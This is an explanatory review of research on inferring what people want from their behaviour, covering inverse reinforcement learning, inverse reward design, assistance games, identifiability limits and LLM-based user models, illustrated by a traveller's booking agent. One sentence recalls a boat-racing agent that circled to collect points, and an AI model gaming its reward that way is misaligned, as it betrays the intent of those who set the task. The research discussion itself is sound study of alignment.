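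These figures show how much teaching can help a learner that uses IRL, but no real people took part, and the optimal strategies assume that the two players have coordinated perfectly beforehand. Dana hasn't agreed on a strategy with her agent. If the workshop robot expects the person to teach, but she makes two staples simply because she slightly prefers them, it will infer that θ is below 0.45 when it is really 0.49. An agent could likewise mistake one of Dana's ordinary bookings for a deliberate signal.

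Amin, Jiang and Singh study repeated IRL, which is closer to Dana's situation. An agent performs a sequence of tasks for a person. Each time the agent surprises the person by doing worse than they would have, the person demonstrates what they wanted. The agent tries to cause as few surprises as possible. Dana would only have to teach the agent when something went wrong, but she would have to notice the problem first.

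Uncertainty about θ can also give an agent a reason to let someone switch it off, which researchers have modelled as the off-switch game.

### A stated goal as evidence

People often write down a reward function instead of demonstrating the behaviour they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that software should treat even a written reward function as evidence about what the person wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

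"Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and drives into it. A reward function that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the missing penalty is no evidence that Alice considers lava safe.

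Inverse reward design formalises this by assuming that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well, by their true standards, in the training environment. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights that Alice wrote and M̃ the environment that she had in mind. Then:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

The software inverts this with Bayes' rule to find which true weights are plausible. β measures how good Alice is at designing reward functions. In one approximation, the software works out how a robot would behave in the training environment with the weights Alice chose, then runs ordinary IRL as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

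Suppose Dana had written the crude scoring formula for flights, which deducts one point for every €2 of the fare, with only daytime journeys in mind. Her agent finds an itinerary that saves €100, or 50 points, but includes a night on an airport bench. She might not mind such a night at all, or she might mind it enough to deduct 80 points. The formula doesn't favour either possibility, because none of the trips she had in mind included a night on a bench. If the agent considers the two equally likely and maximises expected reward, it deducts an average of 40 points for the bench and still books the itinerary.

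To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of plausible reward functions and chooses the plan whose lowest score across the sample is highest. The bench could lower Dana's score by more than the 50 points she would save, so the agent books something else. The agent also needs a reference point for comparing scores, because the zero point of a reward function is arbitrary. In preliminary tests, the researchers got the best results when the reference point was the average features of behaviour in the training environment, which for Dana would be a typical daytime trip.

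The researchers tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also included lava, which covered 5 per cent of them. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward function literally. In another test, one sensor's readings for lava matched a target and the other's matched grass. The written reward function relied on the sensor readings that had worked in training. The robot that used inverse reward design was more cautious and headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

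A harder version gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. The robot still avoided lava when Alice's reward function was a linear function of those measurements. All the methods did worse when the measurements first went through a classifier that sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Similarly, Dana's agent can't be cautious about a night at the airport unless something in its data, such as the length of the stopover, distinguishes that itinerary from the usual ones.

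Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Similarly, Dana's agent might never propose a sleeper train she would love. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea through a series of questions in which the designer compares reward functions, with each question selected because it is expected to reveal the most about the true one. The original method also treats a designer's errors as random, although the same person may well forget the same kind of thing every time.

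### Combining words with actions

Suppose Dana writes "Book me the early train home", and there are trains at 06:40 and 08:40. She could mean either, but she has just reserved a table for breakfast at 07:15, which she would miss if she took the 06:40. Together, the message and the reservation suggest she means the 08:40, though neither would be enough alone.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of inference. They assume that a person works out a plan for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a few steps from the plan. The assistant considers every possible goal and the plans that would achieve it. For each plan, it computes how likely the person's actions would be, and uses a language model to estimate how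 likely her words would be. It combines the two as follows:

P(goal, plan | words, actions) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan)

The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals and plans that remain plausible. It also spreads probability over values of β, so the researchers don't have to assume in advance how reliably the person chooses.

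The formula includes only the person's actions, because counting the assistant's own actions would mislead the assistant. If it had been waiting and treated its waiting as part of the person's plan, it might infer that she had chosen a goal she didn't need help with, which would give it a reason to keep waiting.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 puzzles and 25 household tasks. In the puzzles, a player needs keys to reach one of four gems. In one household task, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, so the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. The table shows the average probability that the software assigned to the person's true goal.

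| Evidence used | Puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A perfect score was impossible because the available evidence could not distinguish some goals. One hundred people judged the puzzles too, and on average they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67. The assistant could also help sensibly before the goal was clear. When a player asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems she might want.

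The comparison is good evidence that words and actions carry different information, because the single-source versions used the same method with either the words or the actions removed. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for Dana. The researchers designed the problems and simulated the person, and the assistant had to check every goal on a short list. They note that this becomes impractical with many possible goals, plans and commands. The assistant also couldn't ask questions, which would often be the easiest way to find out which train Dana means.

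### Assistance with a very large number of goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied cooperative IRL to a problem with far more possible goals than earlier studies, most of which had considered about ten or fewer. They use the more general name "assistance game" for a setting in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. In their game, the assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point and each incorrect one loses a point.

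The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant soon learned to do almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the reward and training, it built only about 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs: a proposal for the assistant's next action, an estimate of the reward still to come, a prediction of the person's next action, and a probability for each type of block at every location. The block probabilities are the intent representation. They serve the same purpose as the probabilities for the value of Dana's time, but the network learns to estimate them by training on many simulated games instead of applying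 Bayes' rule to every possible house. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing system AlphaZero then uses the network's predictions to simulate different sequences of moves and find a good one.

With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated person to compare their assistant with one trained to copy a human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house, while the copying assistant built about 3 per cent.

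To train an assistant this way, the researchers needed a model of how people build. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with the recordings. Two models assumed that people act to maximise their reward, and one of these made the same allowance for noisy choices as Dana's train calculation. Both predicted people's behaviour poorly. The noisy one completed 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25 per cent. Assistants trained with these two models also performed worst. The most useful models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning towards the goal.

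This is a serious problem for standard IRL, which relies on people choosing approximately what is best for them. Adding a single number for how often they slip may not be enough. Dana looks at the first page of results, gets interrupted by a patient and books the hotel she remembers from last time, which isn't how an efficient planner with occasional lapses would choose. Software that treats her booking as the result of a careful comparison of every hotel in the city will draw false conclusions about her preferences.

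Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with 16 real people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the copying assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human. On average, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

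The houses were new to the assistant, so it hadn't memorised the answers. During training, the software had a complete blueprint of every goal and could mark each block as right or wrong. A task like planning a good business trip has no such blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train language models in a similar way, using written task descriptions as the goals, with one model playing the user and another judging the result. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, because it would have to work out a task that only the user knew. They present this as future work. The judge would still miss anything the task descriptions left out.

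### A proposal to keep the reward model separate

If Dana switches to another booking agent, she will want to take the model of her intent with her, preferably in a form that she can correct. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that standard IRL makes this difficult. They summarise its objective as:

max over R, min over π, of [average reward of the expert's behaviour − average reward of policy π]

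The software finds the policy π that earns the most reward under a candidate reward function R, then adjusts R so that the expert's behaviour scores as well as possible relative to π. Each time R changes, the software has to solve for the best policy again. Malomgré and Simoens argue that the resulting reward function is tied to the policies the software happened to try, so developers can't easily correct or reuse it with another agent.

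One proposed method learns a score directly from records of expert behaviour, without training an agent at the same time. The score measures how consistent a situation is with those records, and a separate, adjustable function converts it into a reward. If Dana's past trips all included a hotel, an itinerary with a night at the airport should get a low score. Examples of bad trips could help the software learn what to avoid, but without them it can only infer this from the absence of such trips in her history.

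People could then correct the reward model by adjusting the conversion function, adding examples that fix a particular mistake, or editing the model's internal parameters, although internal edits can damage other things it has learned. Malomgré and Simoens envisage a continuing cycle in which software searches for situations with suspicious scores and groups similar ones. A person reviews the most informative cases and decides what to change. Software then tests whether the change has caused problems elsewhere, and the person gives final approval.

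This proposal appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. Malomgré and Simoens illustrate it with a toy world in which an audit finds a spurious score and a refinement corrects it, but they report no evaluation of the full system. They also describe an unresolved trade-off. Models that compare each case with stored examples are easy to edit but often generalise poorly on complex data, while deep neural networks generalise better but are hard to edit safely.

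A larger difficulty is that the score measures how closely an option resembles Dana's past behaviour, which is different from whether she wants it. Dana has never taken a sleeper train, so one might get a low score even if it would suit her well. In an alignment check, the low score might only prompt a question, but an agent that used the score as its goal would keep steering her towards her old habits.

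## Why the same behaviour fits many different intentions

Software gets better at predicting Dana's next booking as her booking history grows. Finding out why she makes those bookings is harder, and even an endless history may be consistent with several explanations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this ambiguity hardly matters if the software only has to imitate someone, because any reward function that reproduces the behaviour will do. The ambiguity matters a great deal if an agent has to work out what Dana would want in a new situation, and it arises even when her true reward function is in the software's hypothesis space.

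### Rewards that behaviour can't separate

The extreme case is a constant reward function, such as the one that made rested and tired days worth the same to Dana. Anything she does is optimal under it. Software that allows for random mistakes can rule it out, because someone with no preferences would take the train and the bus equally often. Other reward functions are harder to rule out.

Reward shaping changes the numbers without changing which behaviour is best. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

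R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose, without discounting, that Dana's home has a potential of 0, the airport 20 and Hamburg 50. Going to the airport earns her 20 extra points, and flying on to Hamburg earns another 30. The direct train earns all 50 at once. Every route to Hamburg gains 50 points, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change. If she goes home from the airport, she loses the 20 points, so an agent can't collect points by going back and forth, the way the agent in the boat-racing game did by circling. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

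Someone who reads the shaped numbers could still mistake the 20 points for reaching the airport for a preference for airports. Dana might "correct" that number and damage a reward function that had ranked her trips properly.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues worked out how much remains unknown in nearly ideal conditions, where the software has exact data on how often a person chooses each action in each state and where each action leads. The person chooses noisily, following the exponential rule used for Dana's train journeys. Her choices still reveal only an action's total value to her, which combines its immediate reward with the value of whatever comes next.

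Suppose Dana finishes a meeting in Hamburg and can either fly home that evening or stay overnight and fly at midday, for the same price. She takes the evening flight 82 per cent of the time. She may dislike hotels enough to pay €30 to avoid a night in one, or she may not mind hotels but value breakfast at home at €30. With β at 0.05 per euro, both explanations predict the same behaviour. Their predictions would differ if the airline added a flight early enough to get her home for breakfast after a night in the hotel.

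| Chance that Dana flies home in the evening | If she dislikes hotels | If she wants breakfast at home |
|---|---|---|
| Old timetable | 82% | 82% |
| New timetable, with the early flight | 82% | 50% |

No number of trips under the old timetable could have separated the two explanations, but a few dozen under the new one probably would.

Cao and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is much wider than two explanations. One can assign any value *v* to each state, and there will be exactly one reward function *f* that is consistent with those values and with the observed behaviour:

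f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action *a* in state *s*, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state *s′*, and the sum runs over all next states. λ measures how random the choices are and equals 1/β. With ten states and three actions, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The three probabilities in each state add up to one, so the behaviour supplies only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in total, and the remaining ten, one for each state, could be anything.

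Many IRL methods settle this without evidence. According to Cao and colleagues, they tacitly assume that the person is short-sighted. Such a method would attribute Dana's evening flights entirely to the hotel.

Cao and colleagues also prove that a second set of observations can resolve the ambiguity if the reward function stays the same but the effects of actions or the discount rate differ enough. At most one reward function then fits both sets of behaviour, apart from a constant added to every reward. In the example with ten states, comparing the two sets gives 30 equations for 20 unknown state values, and the equations must be varied enough to determine those values. The early flight helps because it changes what staying the night leads to, which a new departure gate wouldn't do.

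Dana's agent can't change how much she discounts the future, so it would have to rely on changes in her circumstances. But her reward function might change at the same time. If her daughter left home in the month the timetable changed, breakfast might no longer matter to Dana. The agent also has to estimate her choice probabilities from a limited number of trips, and if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in those estimates can become large errors in the inferred reward. It learns nothing about situations she never gets into. If no reward function fits both sets of behaviour, some assumption is wrong, possibly the one about how she chooses.

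How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the agent does with the reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if a person's choices fit the software's model of noisy choice, and the software has her exact policy, it will learn a reward function that ranks all policies correctly in that environment. Both explanations of Dana's evening flights give the right ranking under the old timetable and diverge only when something changes.

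Software that assumes Dana always makes the best choice learns less about her preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish reward functions that agree only on the best policies from those that rank all policies in the same order. If Dana always took the train, her history would show that she preferred it to the bus and the car, but not which of the two she would choose during a rail strike. Her occasional lapses help show this because she lapses more often into options she likes nearly as much as the train.

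### When the way of choosing is unknown too

So far the software has had an accurate model of how Dana turns her wishes into choices, apart from some random noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where it has to learn that model as well as her wishes.

1. A person's behaviour results from a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including all her biases and mistakes.
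2. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.
3. A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones.
5. Software that relies on behaviour and simplicity alone therefore has no reason to choose the reasonable pair. It needs assumptions that it can't learn by observation.

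The second premise is easy to prove. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces Dana's actual behaviour will produce it whether she loves her patients or hates them. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the software is given what she would do in every possible situation.

Three pairs that fit any behaviour support the third premise. The pairs describe three very different people who would all make the same bookings.

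| Person | How she chooses | What she wants | What an agent that served her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | One point for whatever she in fact does, nothing for anything else | Repeat all her habits, including her mistakes |
| Exactly anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Minus one point for whatever she does, nothing for anything else | Anything except what she would do |
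| Indifferent | Follows fixed habits regardless of reward | Nothing in particular | Anything at all |

An alignment check built on the first person would flag every departure from Dana's habits, one built on the second would flag the habits themselves, and one built on the third would flag nothing. No future booking could show which of the three was right.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits Dana's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, which sets a minimum length. Adding "and she wants whatever she does" to a program that reproduces her behaviour takes only a line or two more. The three absurd pairs are therefore all close to the minimum length.

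Even if the shortest program for Dana's behaviour contains her real wishes, as one might expect since they produce that behaviour, the software could still read off the wrong reward. The construction works on that program too, because it takes the behaviour the program generates and relabels it.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it without proving it. A reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person over time, so any particular reasonable explanation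 contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

Part of the conclusion holds even if the fourth premise is false. Reversing both the correct reward function and the correct planner gives an explanation in which Dana wants the opposite of what she really wants and acts against those wants. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer than the correct one, so we can't use simplicity to tell them apart. This depends on the programming language used to measure length, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is very short, but they would have to know that explanation first.

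Misreading a principal's intent could in principle lead to very bad choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. If the principal's behaviour rules out no reward function, it can't rule out that one.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help reveal their intention. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a poker hand that only four tens can beat. Her opponent Bob is unlikely to have four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, or she may have the opposite goal of letting Bob win, to flatter him, and be judging by his confidence. Someone who could see that she had calculated the odds and ignored Bob's manner would know that she wanted the money. For Dana, a record of which flights she compared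 before booking might help in a similar way, though software would still need assumptions to interpret it.

### How much a wrong model of choice matters

IRL methods mostly avoid this problem by assuming a planner, usually one that makes random mistakes, but the assumption is wrong. Skalse and Abate give two common examples in their survey of the problem. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, while psychologists have found that people give extra weight to the immediate future and often care about risk itself.

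Systematic mistakes, unlike random ones, don't tend to average out. Suppose Dana can fly home in the evening, or save €60 by leaving at dawn and being tired all day. On the day itself, she would pay €100 not to be tired. But when booking, she gives the next day only half its weight, so she values avoiding the tiredness at €50 and slightly prefers the dawn flight. With β at 0.05, she chooses it about 62 per cent of the time, so suppose she takes it on six trips out of ten.

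The software starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that a tired day costs her €40 or that it costs her €100. If it assumes that she makes only random mistakes, it assigns 99.8 per cent to €40 after the ten trips. If it accounts for her giving the next day half its weight, it assigns 93 per cent to €100. Under the incorrect assumption that her mistakes are only random, further trips would raise the probability of €40 even more.

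Halving the weight given to tomorrow is a large bias, and researchers disagree about whether small ones are also dangerous. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins with a pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as the power setting on an engine. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value.

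The proof constructs someone who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but with a strong attraction to tiny regions around the very actions that the software has observed. Hong and colleagues consider this person unrealistic. They then prove a more optimistic result for people whose choices respond smoothly to what they want:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed choices

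The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* is larger when similar reward functions lead to more clearly different choices. Halving the divergence halves the maximum error, so better models of people should lead to better inferences.

The smoothness condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as some reward increases, further increases can't make it more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition, because going up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between.

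The guarantee can also be very loose. If a person has false beliefs about what her actions do, the upper bound on the divergence includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 when the discount factor γ is 0.98, as in one of the experiments.

In experiments, Hong and colleagues found no sign of small modelling errors causing huge mistakes in inference. In one test, software inferred the value of a distant goal in a grid from the behaviour of simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or were short-sighted. In another, ten real people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, and the software had to infer the location of the landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The inferred location became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way people really played. However,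 the software had to infer only one number in each task, and the researchers assumed that the data could identify it.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate criticise that assumption, saying that most real cases violate it. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Suppose sleep is the only thing at stake, and one function gives an hour of it 0.01 points while another gives it −0.01. The values are close, but the functions rank all plans in opposite orders. Functions that give an hour of sleep 1 and 100 points are much further apart numerically but rank plans identically.

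Skalse and Abate's measure removes differences that never affect how policies are ranked, such as shaping and scale, before comparing two reward functions. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both functions rank all policies identically. They count a model of how someone chooses as robust to a mistake if the learned reward is guaranteed to stay within a chosen distance of the true one. By this standard, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

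These results are compatible because Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function under consideration, while Hong and colleagues describe average errors under favourable conditions. Hong's results are a good reason to keep improving models of people, but not to trust an inferred reward when a mistake would be very harmful.

The kind of error seems to matter more than its exact size. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that software did very badly when it assumed a biased person's mistakes were random. In many cases it did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. For Dana's tired days, it may be enough to know that she undervalues tomorrow, without knowing exactly how much.

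### What can narrow the possibilities

One response is to learn people's biases from data, which Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 by learning the model of choice and the reward function in separate steps. Dana's agent could study trips whose purpose she had stated, see where she went wrong, and allow for the same mistakes on other trips. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because Dana has supplied the goal for some of the trips, but it assumes that she makes the same mistakes on the rest. Shah and colleagues found it difficult to learn the biases without prior knowledge of them.

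Another response is to use more kinds of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating every kind of feedback as a choice the person makes, often implicitly, based on what she wants. This covers demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and switching it off. If Dana cancels a booking, she has chosen cancelling over leaving it alone. Software can then combine this evidence using Bayes' rule.

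A question can also replace a second environment. The agent could ask Dana whether she would still fly home in the evening if she could be back for breakfast either way. If she says she would stay, and her answers are as noisy as her bookings, the probability that breakfast is her reason rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If she answers more carefully than she books, with β at 0.1, it rises to 91 per cent. The agent must therefore judge how reliable each kind of feedback is and which alternatives she had in mind. Research by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, cited by Skalse and Abate, shows that mistakes about the available alternatives can be catastrophic.

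But answers are behaviour too. If Dana were exactly anti-rational, she would answer every question wrongly, and software with no prior view of her rationality could not work out her intent from her answers. More feedback helps once the software assumes that people mostly try to tell the truth and get what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a sensible choice. They observe that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, which suggests that people share these assumptions. They hope that a small set would be enough for software to infer the rest, but nobody has shown how small it could be.

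Such an assumption is unavoidable because Dana's bookings on tired days fit two explanations. She may be giving tomorrow half its weight by mistake, in which case the agent should usually buy the evening flight. Or she may really care half as much about tomorrow, in which case the dawn flight is right. She could settle the question with a line in her written record, such as "when I'm tired I wish I had paid more", which at least lets her see and change the assumption.

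An agent that influences Dana's choices creates a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products. Dana's agent could make the same mistake if it always lists one airline first and then concludes from her bookings that she prefers that airline.

Finally, an alignment check may only have to rank a few flights, and shaping doesn't change the ranking of complete trips that begin and end in the same places. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking either, but it can change which trips reach a fixed pass mark. The crude formula that starts every flight at 100 points gives the 06:30 to Hamburg a score of −84.5. If it started at 200, the ranking would be the same, but the 06:30 would score 15.5 and pass a check that rejected only negative scores.

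A wrong model of choice is more serious because it can reverse the ranking, but it may affect only some decisions. If avoiding a tired day is worth between €40 and €100 to Dana, she should take the evening flight when it costs €20 more than the dawn flight, and the dawn flight when the evening one costs €200 more. The agent only needs to ask her when the difference is between €40 and €100. This works if the range includes the true figure. Software that had already settled on €40 after ten misleading trips would not ask.

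## Language models that learn or imitate one person

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a list of things that Dana might care about before it can weigh the evidence for each. A language model can write the list itself, and its hypotheses can include roughly anything people can express in ordinary language. If Dana cancels one hotel and books another three streets back from the main road, the model can suggest that she wants a quiet room, even though nobody included noise in a reward function.

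The model also contains assumptions about how people choose, such as that someone who cancels a booking probably disliked something about it. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, software can't learn such assumptions from Dana's behaviour alone. A language model learns them from text in which people explain and judge each other's actions. Most are probably sensible, but they are spread through the model's internal numbers, so Dana can't read and correct them as she could a line in her written record.

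### Learning from corrections to a draft

Dana's agent also writes emails to hotels, suppliers and the partner practice. When she changes a draft before sending it, her edits are evidence of what she wanted, and providing that evidence takes no extra effort. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a learning framework called PRELUDE on this idea, with an algorithm called CIPHER. CIPHER represents intent as a growing list that pairs each past situation with a short description of what the user wanted there, such as "informal, short, no closing", and leaves the language model unchanged.

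1. Dana asks for an email to a supplier. The software converts her request and its context into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar contexts get similar numbers.
2. It looks up the most similar past contexts (one or five in the experiments) and retrieves the preference stored with each. If there are several, the language model combines them into one description.
3. The model writes a draft that follows this description.
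4. Dana edits the draft. The software measures the edit cost, which is the smallest number of words or word fragments that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to her version.
5. If the cost is above a threshold, the model writes a new description that best explains her changes. Otherwise the software keeps the description it used. In both cases it stores the result with the context.

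The last step treats a lack of edits as approval. Gao and colleagues did this because a model that has to explain an unedited draft will infer that the user has no preferences. But Dana may send a stiff email unchanged because a patient is waiting, and the software will reuse the stiff style next time.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4, which wrote the drafts and played the user. The simulated user had a fixed hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles. The table shows how much the simulated user edited the drafts in total over 200 documents.

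| Agent | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Two methods that learned a single description for all documents did worse on the summaries than the agent that learned nothing. Software would fail Dana in the same way if it learned to be brisk from her emails to airlines and then wrote briskly to a bereaved friend.

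The researchers also checked whether each learned description was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other types of document. For the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing on emails, it was closer only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Another version reached 49 per cent but needed more editing. Three runs are too few to draw firm conclusions about the gap between versions, but needing less editing is clearly not the same as understanding the preference. A vague description such as "concise and clear" can save Dana a lot of typing while capturing little of what she wants.

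In a test with three participants, they left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77 per cent for the agent that knew the preference. The researchers had given them the preferences to apply, so the test didn't cover anyone's own wishes. A current model would probably write better descriptions than GPT-4 from the same edits, but it would still learn only about what Dana edits.

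### Learning from everything on the screen

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that collects much broader evidence: whatever a person does on a computer, including screenshots, notifications and file activity. From this it builds a general user model, a collection of statements about the person in ordinary language, called propositions, each with a confidence score.

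In one example, a wedding invitation appears on the screen. The model records that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0. It also records that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of only 0.4 because nothing on the screen mentions a suit. Each proposition comes with the observations that support it, the reasoning behind it, and a decay factor, which is higher for propositions that stay current longer. "Is a PhD student" has a factor of 1.0, and "is debugging a memory leak" has a factor of 0.6.

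Dana's disputed Friday flight can show how the model updates. Suppose a message from her colleague appears on her screen: "I'll open up on Friday."

1. An audit module estimates whether Dana would expect this information to go into the model, and filters it out if she wouldn't.
2. A "propose" module turns the message into a proposition, such as "A colleague is opening the clinic this Friday", with high confidence and rapid decay.
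3. A "retrieve" module searches for related propositions and finds "Dana must be at the clinic by eight on working days".
4. A "revise" module reconsiders the older proposition and adds that someone else can open the clinic.

An alignment check on the flight that lands at 07:10 could now pass without a message to Dana, because the software learned the relevant information from a conversation unrelated to flights. But if the module wrongly infers that the colleague opens every Friday, the agent will book the same flight next month and nobody will be there to let the patients in.

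The confidence scores are therefore important, but the language model writes them directly instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule. Shaikh and colleagues say that the way language models learn from context can be "loosely interpreted" as Bayesian updating, which is a reason to test the scores but doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. They built models from the recent email of 18 people, who rated 76 per cent of all the propositions about themselves as accurate, and 100 per cent of those with the highest confidence. In a second study, five people let the software monitor their screens for five days, with similar results. Two of them asked to keep an assistant that used the model.

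Good confidence scores help with alignment checks because the agent can act on the reliable propositions and ask about the others. But the accuracy figure covers only the propositions that the model produced. A model with ten true statements about Dana's flights and none about her sleep would score 100 per cent. The participants also judged only whether statements about them were true, and producing true statements about people is easier than predicting what they would choose. For example, "Prefers to arrive well prepared" is true of nearly everybody and rules out very few flights.

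Dana can read, edit, delete and add propositions, as she can with her written record. But the software has access to everything she sees on her computer. On a doctor's computer that includes patient records, so a single mistake by the audit module could put a patient's diagnosis into a file about travel.

### What a digital twin's accuracy means

A digital twin answers as Dana would instead of describing her, so the agent could ask the twin whether it would take a particular flight. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, point out that the term comes from industrial engineering, where a digital twin precisely mirrors a physical system such as a machine. They worry that the name makes personalised language models seem scientifically credible.

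The best-known evidence in favour of twins comes from a study of 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, then answered surveys and took part in experiments. The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), became known for the figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the twins matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as the people matched their own answers when they took the same survey again two weeks later. Because people changed some of their answers, the twins were right less than 85 per cent of the time.

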